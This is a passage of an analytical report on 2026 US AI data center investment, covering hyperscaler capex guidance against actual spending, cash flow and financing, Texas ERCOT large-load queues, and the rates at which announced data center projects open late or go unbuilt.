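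A US-only measure avoids one of these guesses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an overview of its research, puts investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. With GDP at a little over $31 trillion a year, 1.4% is about $440 billion. Data center construction was then around $60 billion a year, or 0.2% of GDP. The 1.4% figure measures investment rather than the contribution to US output, since much of the hardware is imported and GDP excludes imports.

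### The track record of guidance

Companies that publish an annual capex forecast, known as guidance, usually release it with their fourth-quarter results in late January or early February. The table compares that first forecast with actual spending or, for 2026, with the latest plan. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The last column shows the difference from the first forecast, using the midpoint if the forecast was a range.

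| Year | Company | Guidance at start of year | Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Alphabet | in line with 2022 (31) | 32 | +2% |
| 2023 | Meta | 30–33 | 28 | −11% |
| 2024 | Meta | 30–37 | 39 | +17% |
| 2025 | Alphabet | about 75 | 91 | +22% |
| 2025 | Amazon | about 105 | 128 | +22% |
| 2025 | Meta | 60–65 | 72 | +16% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 (plan) | +11% |
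| 2026 | Amazon | about 200 | about 220 (plan) | +10% |
| 2026 | Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 (plan) | +12% |

The table leaves out forecasts that gave only a direction, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's for 2024. Oracle's guidance was further off. The company expected its capex of $7 billion to double in fiscal 2025, but it tripled. Within six months, Oracle also raised its fiscal 2026 forecast from $25 billion to $50 billion.

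Since 2024, guidance has been too low every time. Even in October 2025, Amazon slightly underestimated its spending for that year. It raised its forecast from $118 billion to $125 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* (2025), and then spent $128 billion.

The same may happen in 2026. Amazon's capex was $43.2 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and 陆 gives $53.1 billion for the second and $75.9 billion for the third, for a total of $172 billion. To finish the year at $220 billion, Amazon would have to spend only $48 billion in the fourth quarter, over a third less than in the third. Unless it made some large payments early, it will probably spend more than $220 billion. Alphabet, by contrast, needs to raise its quarterly spending by at least 23% to reach the bottom of its range.

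Microsoft forecasts its capex for each quarter, and its latest forecast was too high. For July to September 2025 it predicted more than $30 billion and spent nearly $35 billion, as CIO Dive reported. For the same months of 2026 it predicted more than $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion, because of the late deliveries. This is only one quarter at one company, but if late deliveries become common, capex could fall short of guidance even while the companies' demand for data centers keeps growing.

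Every forecast that was much too low came from the same boom, so the table is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests. A company can also overspend its budget without building more than it planned. Hood said that higher prices for components, including memory and storage, had pushed up Microsoft's capex in 2026. A 10% increase in Amazon's planned spending therefore doesn't necessarily mean it will build 10% more gigawatts.

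### Cash, debt and new shares

Until recently these companies could pay for their data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that this would soon end: the combined cash capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before investment, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. The results are in billions of dollars:

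| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Cash capex | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | third quarter | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 |
| Alphabet | third quarter | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | third quarter | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Amazon | year to September | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

The first three companies had a combined surplus of about $7 billion in the quarter. Amazon spent $75.9 billion, so it would have needed more than $68 billion of operating cash flow that quarter for the four to break even. It averaged $42 billion a quarter over the year. Epoch AI's projection therefore almost certainly came true for these four. Oracle is unlikely to have changed the result, since its capex already slightly exceeded its operating cash flow in fiscal 2025.

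Alphabet's shortfall is less alarming than it looks because it came from changes in items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and taxes. According to Rijo, these changes absorbed $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash in the quarter, whereas they added $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without them, operating cash flow would have exceeded capex by about $8 billion. Some of them may reverse in later quarters, although a growing stock of AI hardware would keep absorbing cash. Alphabet also plans to spend at least $63 billion in the fourth quarter, which would be hard to cover from operating cash flow even in a good quarter.

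To fill the gap, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter. It also stopped buying back its stock. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027, but Hood said it would seek other funding when terms were attractive.

When a company's free cash flow is negative, further growth in its capex depends partly on lenders and shareholders, who can react faster than the company can change its construction program. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it reported its results, even though AWS had grown at its fastest rate in nearly five years. Negative free cash flow doesn't mean that a company is running out of money, however. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the quarter and has more than $1 trillion in assets.

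AI companies without a large existing business depend much more on outside money. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing at the leading AI companies. In November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that pace.

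Both can be right, because the commitments fall due over many years and Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in one year. But Anthropic can meet its commitments only if it grows much larger, and Epoch AI's conclusion about the immediate future doesn't show whether that will happen.

### Commitments and intentions

Spending guidance is a statement of intent, which a company can change at any earnings call without breaking a contract. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised theirs during 2026.

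A purchase commitment is a contract with a supplier, landlord or power company, and leaving it usually costs money. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that extend past 2031. That is more than five times its planned capex for 2026. The total is a poor guide to construction because commitments can cover electricity and rented computing as well as new buildings. Some commitments are also less firm than others because the contract lets the buyer cancel for a fee or delay delivery.

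Cloud companies also report a backlog, the value of services that customers have agreed to buy. AWS's backlog was $578 billion in September (鲍 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*), and Microsoft's was $677 billion. These contracts bind the customers, but the cloud companies can collect only what those customers are able to pay. Microsoft's backlog grew by 84% in the year to the end of June, or by 25% excluding OpenAI.

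Adding these totals would count the same money several times. If Anthropic agrees to rent computers from Amazon, the contract counts toward both Anthropic's commitments and the AWS backlog. Amazon may then sign its own contracts for the chips, and their cost appears in Amazon's capex when they arrive.

### Could the companies cut back?

Large technology companies have cut their capital expenditure (capex) before. Amazon reduced its capex by 17% in 2023, mainly by building fewer warehouses, after negative free cash flow in 2021 and 2022. Meta cut its capex by 12% in 2023 and spent less than the low end of its guidance. Both companies were still large and profitable, so financial strength alone doesn't prevent a cut.

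The companies could also cut spending more easily than the size of their plans suggests. When an analyst asked in July how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt, Hood replied that processors, the largest part of capex, have fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could order fewer of them. It could also change the timing of most building work. Investors would probably welcome the savings, given their reaction to the October results. Demand is also vulnerable because much of the backlog depends on a few AI companies that must keep growing to pay for their orders. Wang and Chen find signs of a bubble in some parts of the market, including speculative data center projects, and note that capex has in places grown faster than the revenue it is supposed to produce.

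The big cloud companies, however, have more demand than they can serve. Microsoft says that demand still exceeds supply, and revenue at Azure, its cloud platform, grew 48% over the year to the third quarter. AWS revenue grew 39%, and Jassy expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever and a 29% rise in operating cash flow, which suggests it is not being forced to cut back. Microsoft's cloud revenue is also less concentrated than its backlog, with nearly 90% in fiscal 2026 coming from customers other than the leading AI developers. Executives have an interest in sounding confident about demand, but the revenue growth appears in their companies' accounts.

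The technology companies' capital spending will probably keep growing through at least the first half of 2027. Amazon and Microsoft have said they will spend more, and customers are waiting for the capacity. Plans beyond that depend on revenue that AI companies have yet to earn, and the technology companies could reverse those plans within a few quarters.

If the companies cut capex, US construction would probably fall later and by less than capex as a whole. Hood's answer implies that Microsoft would slow its chip orders first, and a half-finished building is worth little until it is finished. The companies would more likely complete the buildings under way, fill them with computers more slowly and postpone the later phases of their campuses. The Census figures could keep rising for several months after new computing capacity began to fall short of the plans.

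## Sizing the pipeline without counting it twice

Forecasters looking further ahead than companies' spending plans extend usually start from the pipeline, which is all the capacity that companies have announced but do not yet operate. Published totals range from 160 GW to more than 1,000 GW. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people count, and none of the totals is a forecast of what will open.

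### The published totals

Sightline Climate, which sells data to energy companies and investors, tracks 190 GW in 777 projects worldwide that companies have announced since 2024. It calls the projects "hyperscale" because they are larger than 50 MW, whether or not a hyperscaler is behind them. At least 16 GW of the total, or about 8%, was due in 2026.

The figure of more than 1,000 GW, from Knuhtsen and colleagues, covers large-load queues across the US. These queues list big electricity users that have asked a utility or grid operator for a connection. Some are not data centers, and a company can join a queue without announcing a project. A large part of the national total is in Texas, where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the grid. *ERCOT Update*, by ERCOT's head (Vegas, 2026), gives 474 GW for its queue.

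| Source | Total | What it covers | Area | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sightline Climate | 190 GW, 777 projects | Projects over 50 MW announced since 2024 | World | Early 2026 |
| Seets and Radde | More than 1,500 sites | Under construction, planned, or land held for later | US | February 2026 |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | More than 1,000 GW | Requests for grid connections | US | June 2026 |
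| Vegas | 474 GW | Requests for grid connections, about 90% for data centers | Most of Texas | June 2026 |

Two other totals are 372 GW on 886 campuses, from the satellite-data firm SynMax, and 160 GW of US projects by 2032, from the investment bank Jefferies. SynMax's campuses average 420 MW and Sightline's projects about 245 MW, so the two lists differ more in project size than in the number of projects. A gap like this would result if one firm counted the later phases of a campus and the other did not.

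Counts of sites also differ. Axios' *America's data center growth hot spots, mapped* reports nearly 3,000 US data centers planned or under construction, almost twice the number that Seets and Radde found for the Pew Research Center. The higher count comes from the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, and an association of technology trade groups.

| | Operating, Pew | Operating, industry groups | Planned, Pew | Planned, industry groups |
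| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | 398 | 663 | 287 | 595 |
| Texas | 296 | 405 | 170 | 442 |
| Georgia | 94 | 162 | 141 | 285 |
| Pennsylvania | 78 | 98 | 51 | 184 |
| US | over 3,000 | over 4,000 | over 1,500 | nearly 3,000 |

The two counts differ by about a third on operating sites and by nearly a factor of two on planned ones. Part of the gap probably comes from how each group divides a campus into data centers, since the counts differ even for sites that already exist. Planned sites are also harder to verify, and Pew's count leaves out doubtful projects. Neither count can be converted to gigawatts, because a planned site could be 5 MW or 5 GW.

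### Why the totals are too high

Developers approach more than one utility before they commit to a location because power, prices and permits are all uncertain (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*). Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data center and requests 500 MW from each of three utilities. The queues now hold 1,500 MW. If the developer builds the data center, two-thirds of the requested capacity will still drop out of the queues. Queues can therefore have a low completion rate even if every developer builds what it planned.

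Xie and colleagues compare this with the queues for power plants, where wind, solar and storage developers have long filed in several places at once. Historically, fewer than a quarter of those projects reached commercial operation. The precedent is useful, but the rest include both duplicates and projects that failed, so the figure doesn't show how much of a data center queue is duplication. Nobody has published a good estimate of duplication in data center queues for the US as a whole.

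Large companies add to the duplication too. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, hyperscalers and other leading operators routinely hold land in several places and leave some of it unused.

Adding up press releases creates another kind of duplicate, because several companies may announce the same campus. Lancium, Crusoe and OpenAI have each publicized the Abilene site, as its landowner, builder and user respectively. A list of projects by company could count its 1.2 GW three times.

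Other connection requests have no data center behind them. Argus Media's *Texas power sector seeks 'real' load behind AI hype* (2026) describes developers and utilities complaining of "ghost" applications from land speculators. A speculator loses very little if the utility refuses the connection, and the land becomes much more valuable to a data center developer if the utility grants it. Some landowners succeed this way, as Lancium did at Abilene.

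The three Texas projects from the first section show how these problems distort a total:

| Project | Full size | Promised for 2026 | Progress by June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data City | 5 GW | 300 MW | No news since the announcement and no visible work |
| APR Energy | 400 MW | A first phase "in early 2026", size not given | No news since the announcement |
| CloudBurst | 1.2 GW | 50 MW by the third quarter, later the fourth | Ground broken and county approval granted, but no shell |

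Adding up the projects' full sizes would give 6.6 GW for 2026, while the companies promised 350 MW plus an unspecified amount from APR Energy's first phase.

But the three shouldn't be discounted equally. When CloudBurst announced its project in February 2025, it still lacked many approvals, and Knuhtsen and colleagues considered the original date unrealistic from the start. They now say the company is making good progress. Energy Abundance, the company behind Data City, had a website with little on it besides a contact button. Removing all three from a 2026 forecast would be sensible, but a 2029 forecast without them would probably miss a campus that gets built.

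### Why the totals can also be too low

Public lists are weakest for companies that build without much publicity. Sightline found only about 5 GW under construction among the projects due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues used satellite images and counted more than that at the two largest hyperscalers alone, before adding anything built by outside developers. They sell a rival data set, and their count may include buildings due after 2026, which would make the comparison unfair. Even so, a list of announcements is bound to miss some buildings that appear in satellite images.

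Grid-connection queues can miss data centers with their own power plants, which may not need a connection or may not wait for one. Enverus, an energy data firm, identified 23 projects in Texas, totaling about 12 GW, that had bypassed the queue by generating power on site. That is twice the large-load capacity already running on the ERCOT grid.

Many small data centers fall below the size thresholds, but they add little to total capacity. Projects that nobody has proposed yet matter more. Xie and colleagues note that large AI data centers often arrive within 12 to 24 months, much faster than new power plants or transmission lines. A list made today could therefore include nearly everything large that will open in the next year and still miss much of what will open in 2029.

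These omissions don't cancel out the duplicates, because the double-counted capacity is mostly in early plans with distant or unrealistic dates, while the missing capacity includes buildings that are nearly finished. Even if the total were about right, a forecast based on it would still get individual years wrong.

### Texas: five times the record peak

ERCOT's large load queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By April 2026, state officials were telling legislators that requests totaled about 410 GW, according to CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design*. The grid's peak demand record is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

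ERCOT's monthly report for April had a slightly higher total, 445.8 GW through 2033. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the breakdown:

| Stage in April 2026 | GW | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning studies approved | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
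| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The total includes load that is already running, not just planned load. The largest category is more mixed than its name suggests. In most cases ERCOT lacks the information to begin a review. But according to definitions published by the National Academies, the category also includes megawatts that ERCOT reviewed and did not approve, which stay there until ERCOT finds a way to connect them or the customer cancels.

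Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, was meant to make such requests more expensive. Applicants seeking 75 MW or more must show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, and accept that the grid operator can cut their power in an emergency. The utility AEP Texas also lists criteria that include proof of financial capability, money up front for construction, and a disclosure rule aimed at duplicates, which covers planned power sources and overlapping requests.

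A $100,000 fee is unlikely to deter anyone hoping to sell a gigawatt site. The financial security required by ERCOT's new rules is a stronger deterrent, at $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt. A landowner without a tenant may struggle to raise that much, but for a company that intends to build, it is less than half a percent of the cost of the campus, even excluding chips.

Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June that speculative filings had started to slow, but the totals don't show a slowdown. ERCOT's count rose to 474 GW in June, and the categories in its July 28 breakdown add up to about 498 GW. The law may be working anyway, since regulators approved the main rules only on June 18 and a request can stay on the list long after the developer has lost interest. The number of projects that meet the law's requirements is a better test of it than the size of the queue.

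### What later filters left in

The June rules created Batch Zero, a single study of many large projects, to replace ERCOT's project-by-project studies. It is meant to determine how much power each project can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. To enter, a project needed a dynamic model, which simulates how the site would react to a disturbance on the grid, and an earlier study that met ERCOT's criteria. Both were due by July 10.

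About 205 GW in 326 projects met these conditions, according to Vegas' preliminary figures. Another 274 GW had no qualifying study, and 20 GW had a study but no model. The test removed more than half of the queue, but the rest was still more than twice the record peak.

"Eligible" meant only that the paperwork existed. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the projects before any could advance. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the audit covers 250 to 300 projects with roughly 200 GW. For its own checks, ERCOT planned to ask a sample of applicants for land agreements, construction agreements, contracts with the eventual users and purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times. These are much harder to produce without a real project. Applicants who fail or don't respond will be disqualified, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will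 Be Done in December*.

Utility Dive reported that ERCOT was aiming to file the results around December 10. They should be the best public evidence so far of how much of a large queue is backed by contracts. A project that fails could return in another batch, which ERCOT plans to start around June 2027.

Private estimates of the serious share are much lower. Knuhtsen and colleagues classified 311 GW of the 410 GW in April as "phantom" demand, which leaves about 100 GW. Enverus expected only 55 projects, totaling 21.7 GW, to enter Batch Zero. ERCOT's preliminary figure of 205 GW is more than nine times that, partly because Enverus screened only 197 projects. But Enverus was forecasting which projects would qualify, and its forecast was far too low unless the audit removes most of the 205 GW.

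### How planners discount the requests

Grid planners include only part of the requested load in their forecasts. If they included all of it, they would build far too many power lines and make other customers pay for them, but if they ignored it, they could run short of power. The share they include depends heavily on the test they use.

Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, had 289 GW of requests at the end of March and 298 GW three months later. Utility Dive reports that Oncor had submitted a forecast of about 127 GW to ERCOT before the Batch Zero rules existed, and that about 44 GW later qualified. The table shows these figures beside the statewide ones.

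| Estimate | Requests | Load kept | Share kept | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2032 | 446 GW | over 250 GW | about 56% | Forecast made before Batch Zero |
| Oncor's forecast | 289 GW | 127 GW | 44% | Oncor's own qualifying load |
| Batch Zero, all of ERCOT | 498 GW | 205 GW | 41% | Existing study and dynamic model |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | 410 GW | about 100 GW | 24% | The firm's own project tracking |
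| Batch Zero, Oncor | 298 GW | 44 GW | 15% | New financial and technical rules |

These percentages don't measure the chance that a project will be built. A project can fail the Batch Zero test because it applied late, or pass and never find a tenant. One utility's percentage also can't be applied to another. AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted load through 2030 that complied with Senate Bill 6, and 52 GW of data center requests in its active Texas pipeline. Together with Oncor's 44 GW, the contracted load comes to about 85 GW. These better-supported requests from two utilities would be enough to double the state's record peak.

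Planners discounted too little in the preliminary forecast. It put peak demand in 2032 at 367.8 GW, more than four times the record, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. Thomas Gleeson, the chairman of Texas's utility commission, had already told a conference in March that he didn't think there was "a lot of confidence in the numbers".

ERCOT also considered a "realization rate", a discount based on how many computing sites had started up when expected, but recommended using the loads that qualify for Batch Zero instead. A good argument for that choice is that a planner deciding where to put a transmission line needs to know which projects are real, and a realization rate can correct a statewide total but can't identify them. For a forecast of total capacity, the historical rate would be more useful, provided that earlier projects resemble the present ones. There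 was little history to base it on in April, when only 5.9 GW was running.

Planners also have to allow for a real data center using less power than it requested. Xie and colleagues separate the two questions by writing the data center load at any hour as

load = K × s,

where K is the capacity that companies actually build and s, between 0 and 1, is the share in use at that hour. Suppose developers request 1,000 MW, build 600 MW and use 70% of it. The load is 420 MW. Someone who saw only the 420 MW might conclude that 58% of the project had failed, when the developers had left 40% unbuilt. An official load forecast therefore can't be read directly as a forecast of construction.

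Vistra, a large power producer, expects much slower demand growth than the grid operators do. Its chief executive, Jim Burke, said in May that demand would grow by at least 5% to 6% a year through 2030 in ERCOT, and by 2% to 3% in PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest (Utility Dive). At 5% to 6% a year, ERCOT's peak would rise from 85.5 GW to between 104 and 108 GW in four years. ERCOT's own forecast for 2030 was as high as 250 GW. In November Burke again called the queues overstated, "especially in ERCOT" (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra would benefit if investors expected high demand, which makes its caution more credible, though it would also benefit if rivals built fewer power plants.

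### Checking the total against money and chips

Argus Media reports that Crusoe and Vistra now compare the queue with chip shipments, hyperscalers' capital spending and early construction work. This avoids double counting, because a developer can request the same gigawatt from three utilities but needs to buy the chips only once.

The spending figures allow a rough version of this check. About 90% of the 474 GW requested in Texas, or 427 GW, is for data centers. If these requests cover whole sites, about 328 GW would power the servers. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, the servers and their buildings would cost about $14 trillion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion worldwide in 2026. At that rate, building the data centers in the Texas queue alone would take nearly twenty years of their combined capex.

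Building the 205 GW eligible for Batch Zero would take more than eight years of the same spending, if data centers make up 90% of that capacity too. It could take less time, because capex is still rising and other companies are also investing. But those four companies also build in the rest of the US and abroad, and they spend much of their money on other things. Even the shortened Texas list almost certainly contains far more capacity than anyone will pay for by 2032.

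## What share of announced projects goes unbuilt or late

Even with duplicates removed, a list of announced projects includes some that will open late and some that will never open. Roughly a quarter to a half of the data center capacity due in a given year misses its date. The share that never opens is much harder to measure, because most projects were announced too recently for their outcome to be known. News reports have often combined late and unbuilt projects into a single figure of "half".

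### How many projects open late

In February, Sightline Climate analyst Wang (2026) forecast in *Data center outlook* that 30% to 50% of the large data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. This forecast, the main source of the "half", covers about 140 projects totaling at least 16 GW.

Wang noted that 26% of capacity slipped in 2025 and another 10% of projects quietly changed their dates. She added that only about 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction in February, although data centers of this size typically take 12 to 18 months to build.

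If only the 5 GW that Sightline had seen under construction could open in time, 69% of the capacity would be late, well above the forecast of 30% to 50%. The forecast implies that 8 to 11 GW will open on time, so at least 3 GW has to come from sites where Sightline had seen no construction. Either those sites would need "dramatic acceleration", as Axios put it in describing the forecast, or Sightline had missed some of the construction.

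It is also unclear whether the 26% is a share of projects or of capacity. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes Sightline using it for both the 110 projects due in 2025 and their capacity. Both could be right if the late projects were of average size. Adding the 10% that moved their dates brings the share to about 36%.

Wang expected 2026 to be worse because developers had planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the current shortages of labor and equipment, according to Latitude Media (2026). She found the most delays among smaller and newer companies, but experienced developers also run late. QTS, which publishes the status of its projects, had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that capacity was promised for the end of 2025 but was still under construction in February 2026.

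A different data set, which Goldman Sachs obtained from the data firm Aterio, gives a similar rate for the past. According to the bank's *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), about 72% of US data centers scheduled to open within the following four quarters did so on time, and 28% did not. The bank's analysts forecast that the on-time share will fall to about 60% for capacity due within a year and about 50% for capacity due within two years.

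The other widely quoted figure, which the Financial Times published in April, comes from the satellite-data firm SynMax. Nearly 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of opening more than three months late, according to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026). SynMax looks for land clearing and foundations in satellite images, then checks its findings against permits, company statements and interviews (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, 2026).

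SynMax and Sightline define lateness differently. A data center due in March 2026 that opens that August is late by SynMax's definition but not by Sightline's, because it still opens in the planned year. One due in December 2026 that opens the next month is late only by Sightline's. Whether a project counts as late can also depend on small differences between sources' dates. According to Cleanview, building permits gave a date of March 2026 for the third and fourth Stargate buildings at Abilene. By SynMax's definition, those buildings are not late if Epoch AI's dates are used, but they may be if Cleanview's are.

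A bigger problem, as with CloudBurst, is establishing how much of a campus was due by a given date. Tom's Hardware describes Vantage's ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, as a 1.4 GW project due in the second half of 2026. Satellite images from early April showed six cleared plots and visible progress on one. SynMax thought that one building might open by the end of the year but was more likely to open in 2027. OpenAI and Oracle, the future users, replied that their sites were on schedule. But according to Epoch AI, Vantage had given late 2026 as the date for only the first building, and the whole campus will take until the last quarter of 2028. Only about a tenth of the 1.4 GW was therefore due in 2026.

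Other estimates use looser tests. The Uptime Institute's "half" refers to proposed sites of more than 100 MW. Its analyst John O'Brien told Robb that many of these had moved quickly, while "a similar number" had made little progress or stalled. The investment bank Jefferies found that construction had started on 12 of 24 GW, but a project that has not started can still open on time if its opening date is far enough away. The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026), from the real estate firm JLL, reports that over half of projects "faced delays" in 2025. That is about twice Sightline's rate for the same year, perhaps because a project can face a delay and make up the time later.

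| Source | Projects covered | Region | What counts as failure | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, 2025 record | 110 large projects due in 2025 | World | Late opening | 26%, plus 10% with new dates |
| Wang, February 2026 forecast | About 140 large projects due in 2026 | World | Not open by the end of 2026 | 30–50% |
| Goldman Sachs, past record | Data centers due within four quarters | US | Late opening | 28% |
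| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 forecast | Capacity due within one year, or two | US | Late opening or cancellation | 40%, or 50% |
| SynMax in Delfineo, April 2026 forecast | Projects due in 2026 | US | At risk of opening over three months late | Nearly 40% |
| Uptime in Robb, January 2026 | Proposals over 100 MW | US and abroad | Never built, or slower than many expect | Half |
| JLL, 2025 record | Data center projects | World | Any delay | Over half |

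These figures measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense. The two past records with the clearest definitions, from Sightline and Goldman Sachs, both show that before 2026 about a quarter of projects opened late. Most of the higher figures are forecasts or use looser definitions.

### From "delayed" to "canceled"

Sightline itself caused some of the later confusion. Wang wrote about late openings, but under a headline that half of the 2026 pipeline "may not materialize". On the day the forecast came out, Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, wrote that about one-third of the year's data centers would open late "or may never be built at all". He cited Wang's view that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. That warning is useful for individual projects, but Sightline had recorded very few cancellations at the time.

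On April 1, Bloomberg cited Sightline's US figures in an article about the industry's dependence on imported electrical equipment. Developers planned to open about 12 GW in 2026, but only about a third was under construction. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) presented this projection as something that had already happened, although the article says "projected to be". Wilkins (2026), in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, went further and wrote that the projects not yet under construction "could, and likely will be, canceled". TechSpot (2026) applied Sightline's worldwide percentages to the US and gave the capacity with no sign of construction as 16 GW instead of 11 GW.

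By October, the year had also been dropped from the claim. The headline that KRDO republished refers to "all planned projects", though projects due in 2026 made up only about 8% of the capacity in Sightline's pipeline. The article came from ProLift, a rigging company, which says in its own summary that nearly half of planned US data centers face delays. A syndication service distributed the article to local news and radio sites, so a search for the claim returns several copies that look like independent reports.

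SynMax's estimate of projects "at risk" of running late changed in the same way within days. Random Chaos turned it into a plain prediction in its headline, *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026* (2026).

In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported on an outlook by the energy intelligence firm Currence. Currence is Sightline Climate, whose founders, Zou and Taylor, announced the new name in June in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* The February and July forecasts should count as one estimate because they come from the same firm and their figures are identical, including the 5 GW "currently" under construction. By July, that construction figure was five months out of date.

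### SemiAnalysis' objection

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that the headlines were wrong because Sightline's list is a poor sample of the industry. The list consists of large, publicly announced projects, so it gives too much weight to giant campuses planned by newcomers and misses much of what experienced companies build. In their view, the "half" figure applies only to the part of the pipeline most likely to be delayed.

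They also argued that most of the capacity Sightline flagged was never going to open in 2026. The developers had not begun construction, and many had no financing, grid studies or equipment orders. SemiAnalysis puts such projects in 2028 or later, so its 2026 forecast doesn't change when one misses a 2026 opening date. Knuhtsen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most cancellations. When a county rejects rezoning for a project that has ordered no equipment, they expect no effect on the capacity opening that year.

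Their main evidence is that their own forecast for the end of 2026 barely changed in six months. It changed by about 1% for hyperscalers' own data centers and by less than 5% for those that developers build and lease out.

Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that serious projects run late. Core Scientific told investors that it would deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025, including capacity at its campus in Denton, Texas. In satellite images from October 2025, several Denton buildings still had no chillers. According to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, the campus was running by mid-2026, about half a year late. A Stargate campus in New Mexico may be delayed much longer. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029 because the pipeline that would supply the site's gas has no approved route.

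BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) reports that companies that have never built a data center are behind 52 of the 100 largest US projects. These 52 projects total 87 GW. Experienced developers are also attempting much larger sites than before. Among the 100 projects, the typical one announced at the end of 2025 was almost nine times as large as the largest its developer had delivered.

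Sightline's list also seems incomplete. It counts nearly 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025, while Goldman Sachs puts the US figure alone at 8.5 GW. Sightline deliberately leaves out smaller sites and anything announced before 2024, which explains part of the difference. With those gaps, the list can't show how much capacity the whole industry will open.

The forecast's stability is weaker evidence, because the forecast could have been wrong all along. Knuhtsen and colleagues also write that they "successfully predicted" how much power CoreWeave would have in use by the end of 2026, but they wrote this in June, when their prediction matched the company's own guidance and the outcome was not yet known.

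### One list, checked nine months later

A better way to judge a list of planned projects is to save a copy and later check which ones opened on time. SynMax did this in *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, using records from its partner Industrial Info Resources (IIR), which tracks industrial projects. On September 8, 2025, IIR's database had 168 data center projects, totaling 11 GW, due by June 30, 2026. About half of that capacity, 5.5 GW, opened on time.

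Half of the listed capacity was late. Even so, about 10 GW of data centers opened by June 2026, almost as much as the list had scheduled, because about 5.3 GW came from projects added to the database after September. Developers rarely take a large data center from announcement to opening in nine months, so most of these projects were probably already under construction in September but missing from the database.

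The completion rate of a list is not enough to forecast total capacity, because unlisted projects also open. A forecast that counted the whole list would have been 11 GW, only about 10% too high. One that correctly treated half of the list as late, but left out unlisted projects, would have been 5.5 GW, little more than half of what opened. The first forecast was close because unlisted projects largely replaced the late ones, which may not happen in another year. Goldman Sachs also notes that projects not yet in the pipeline could push additions above the schedule.

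SynMax gives a total of 10 GW, but the 5.5 GW from the list and the 5.3 GW from later additions sum to 10.8 GW. If the total and the additions are both right, only 4.7 GW came from the list, which would lower the list's completion rate from 50% to 43%.

SynMax also used the list to test its own forecasts. For each site, it estimates an earliest, a median and a latest completion date from the progress visible from space and how long past projects took from the same stage. It compares these dates with the opening date on the list. If the listed date is before SynMax's earliest date, the developer would have to build faster than SynMax thinks possible. The table treats the projects that SynMax counts as "successfully identified" as late, which is the reading that fits its totals.

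| Opening date on the list | Projects | Capacity | Late projects | Late capacity | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
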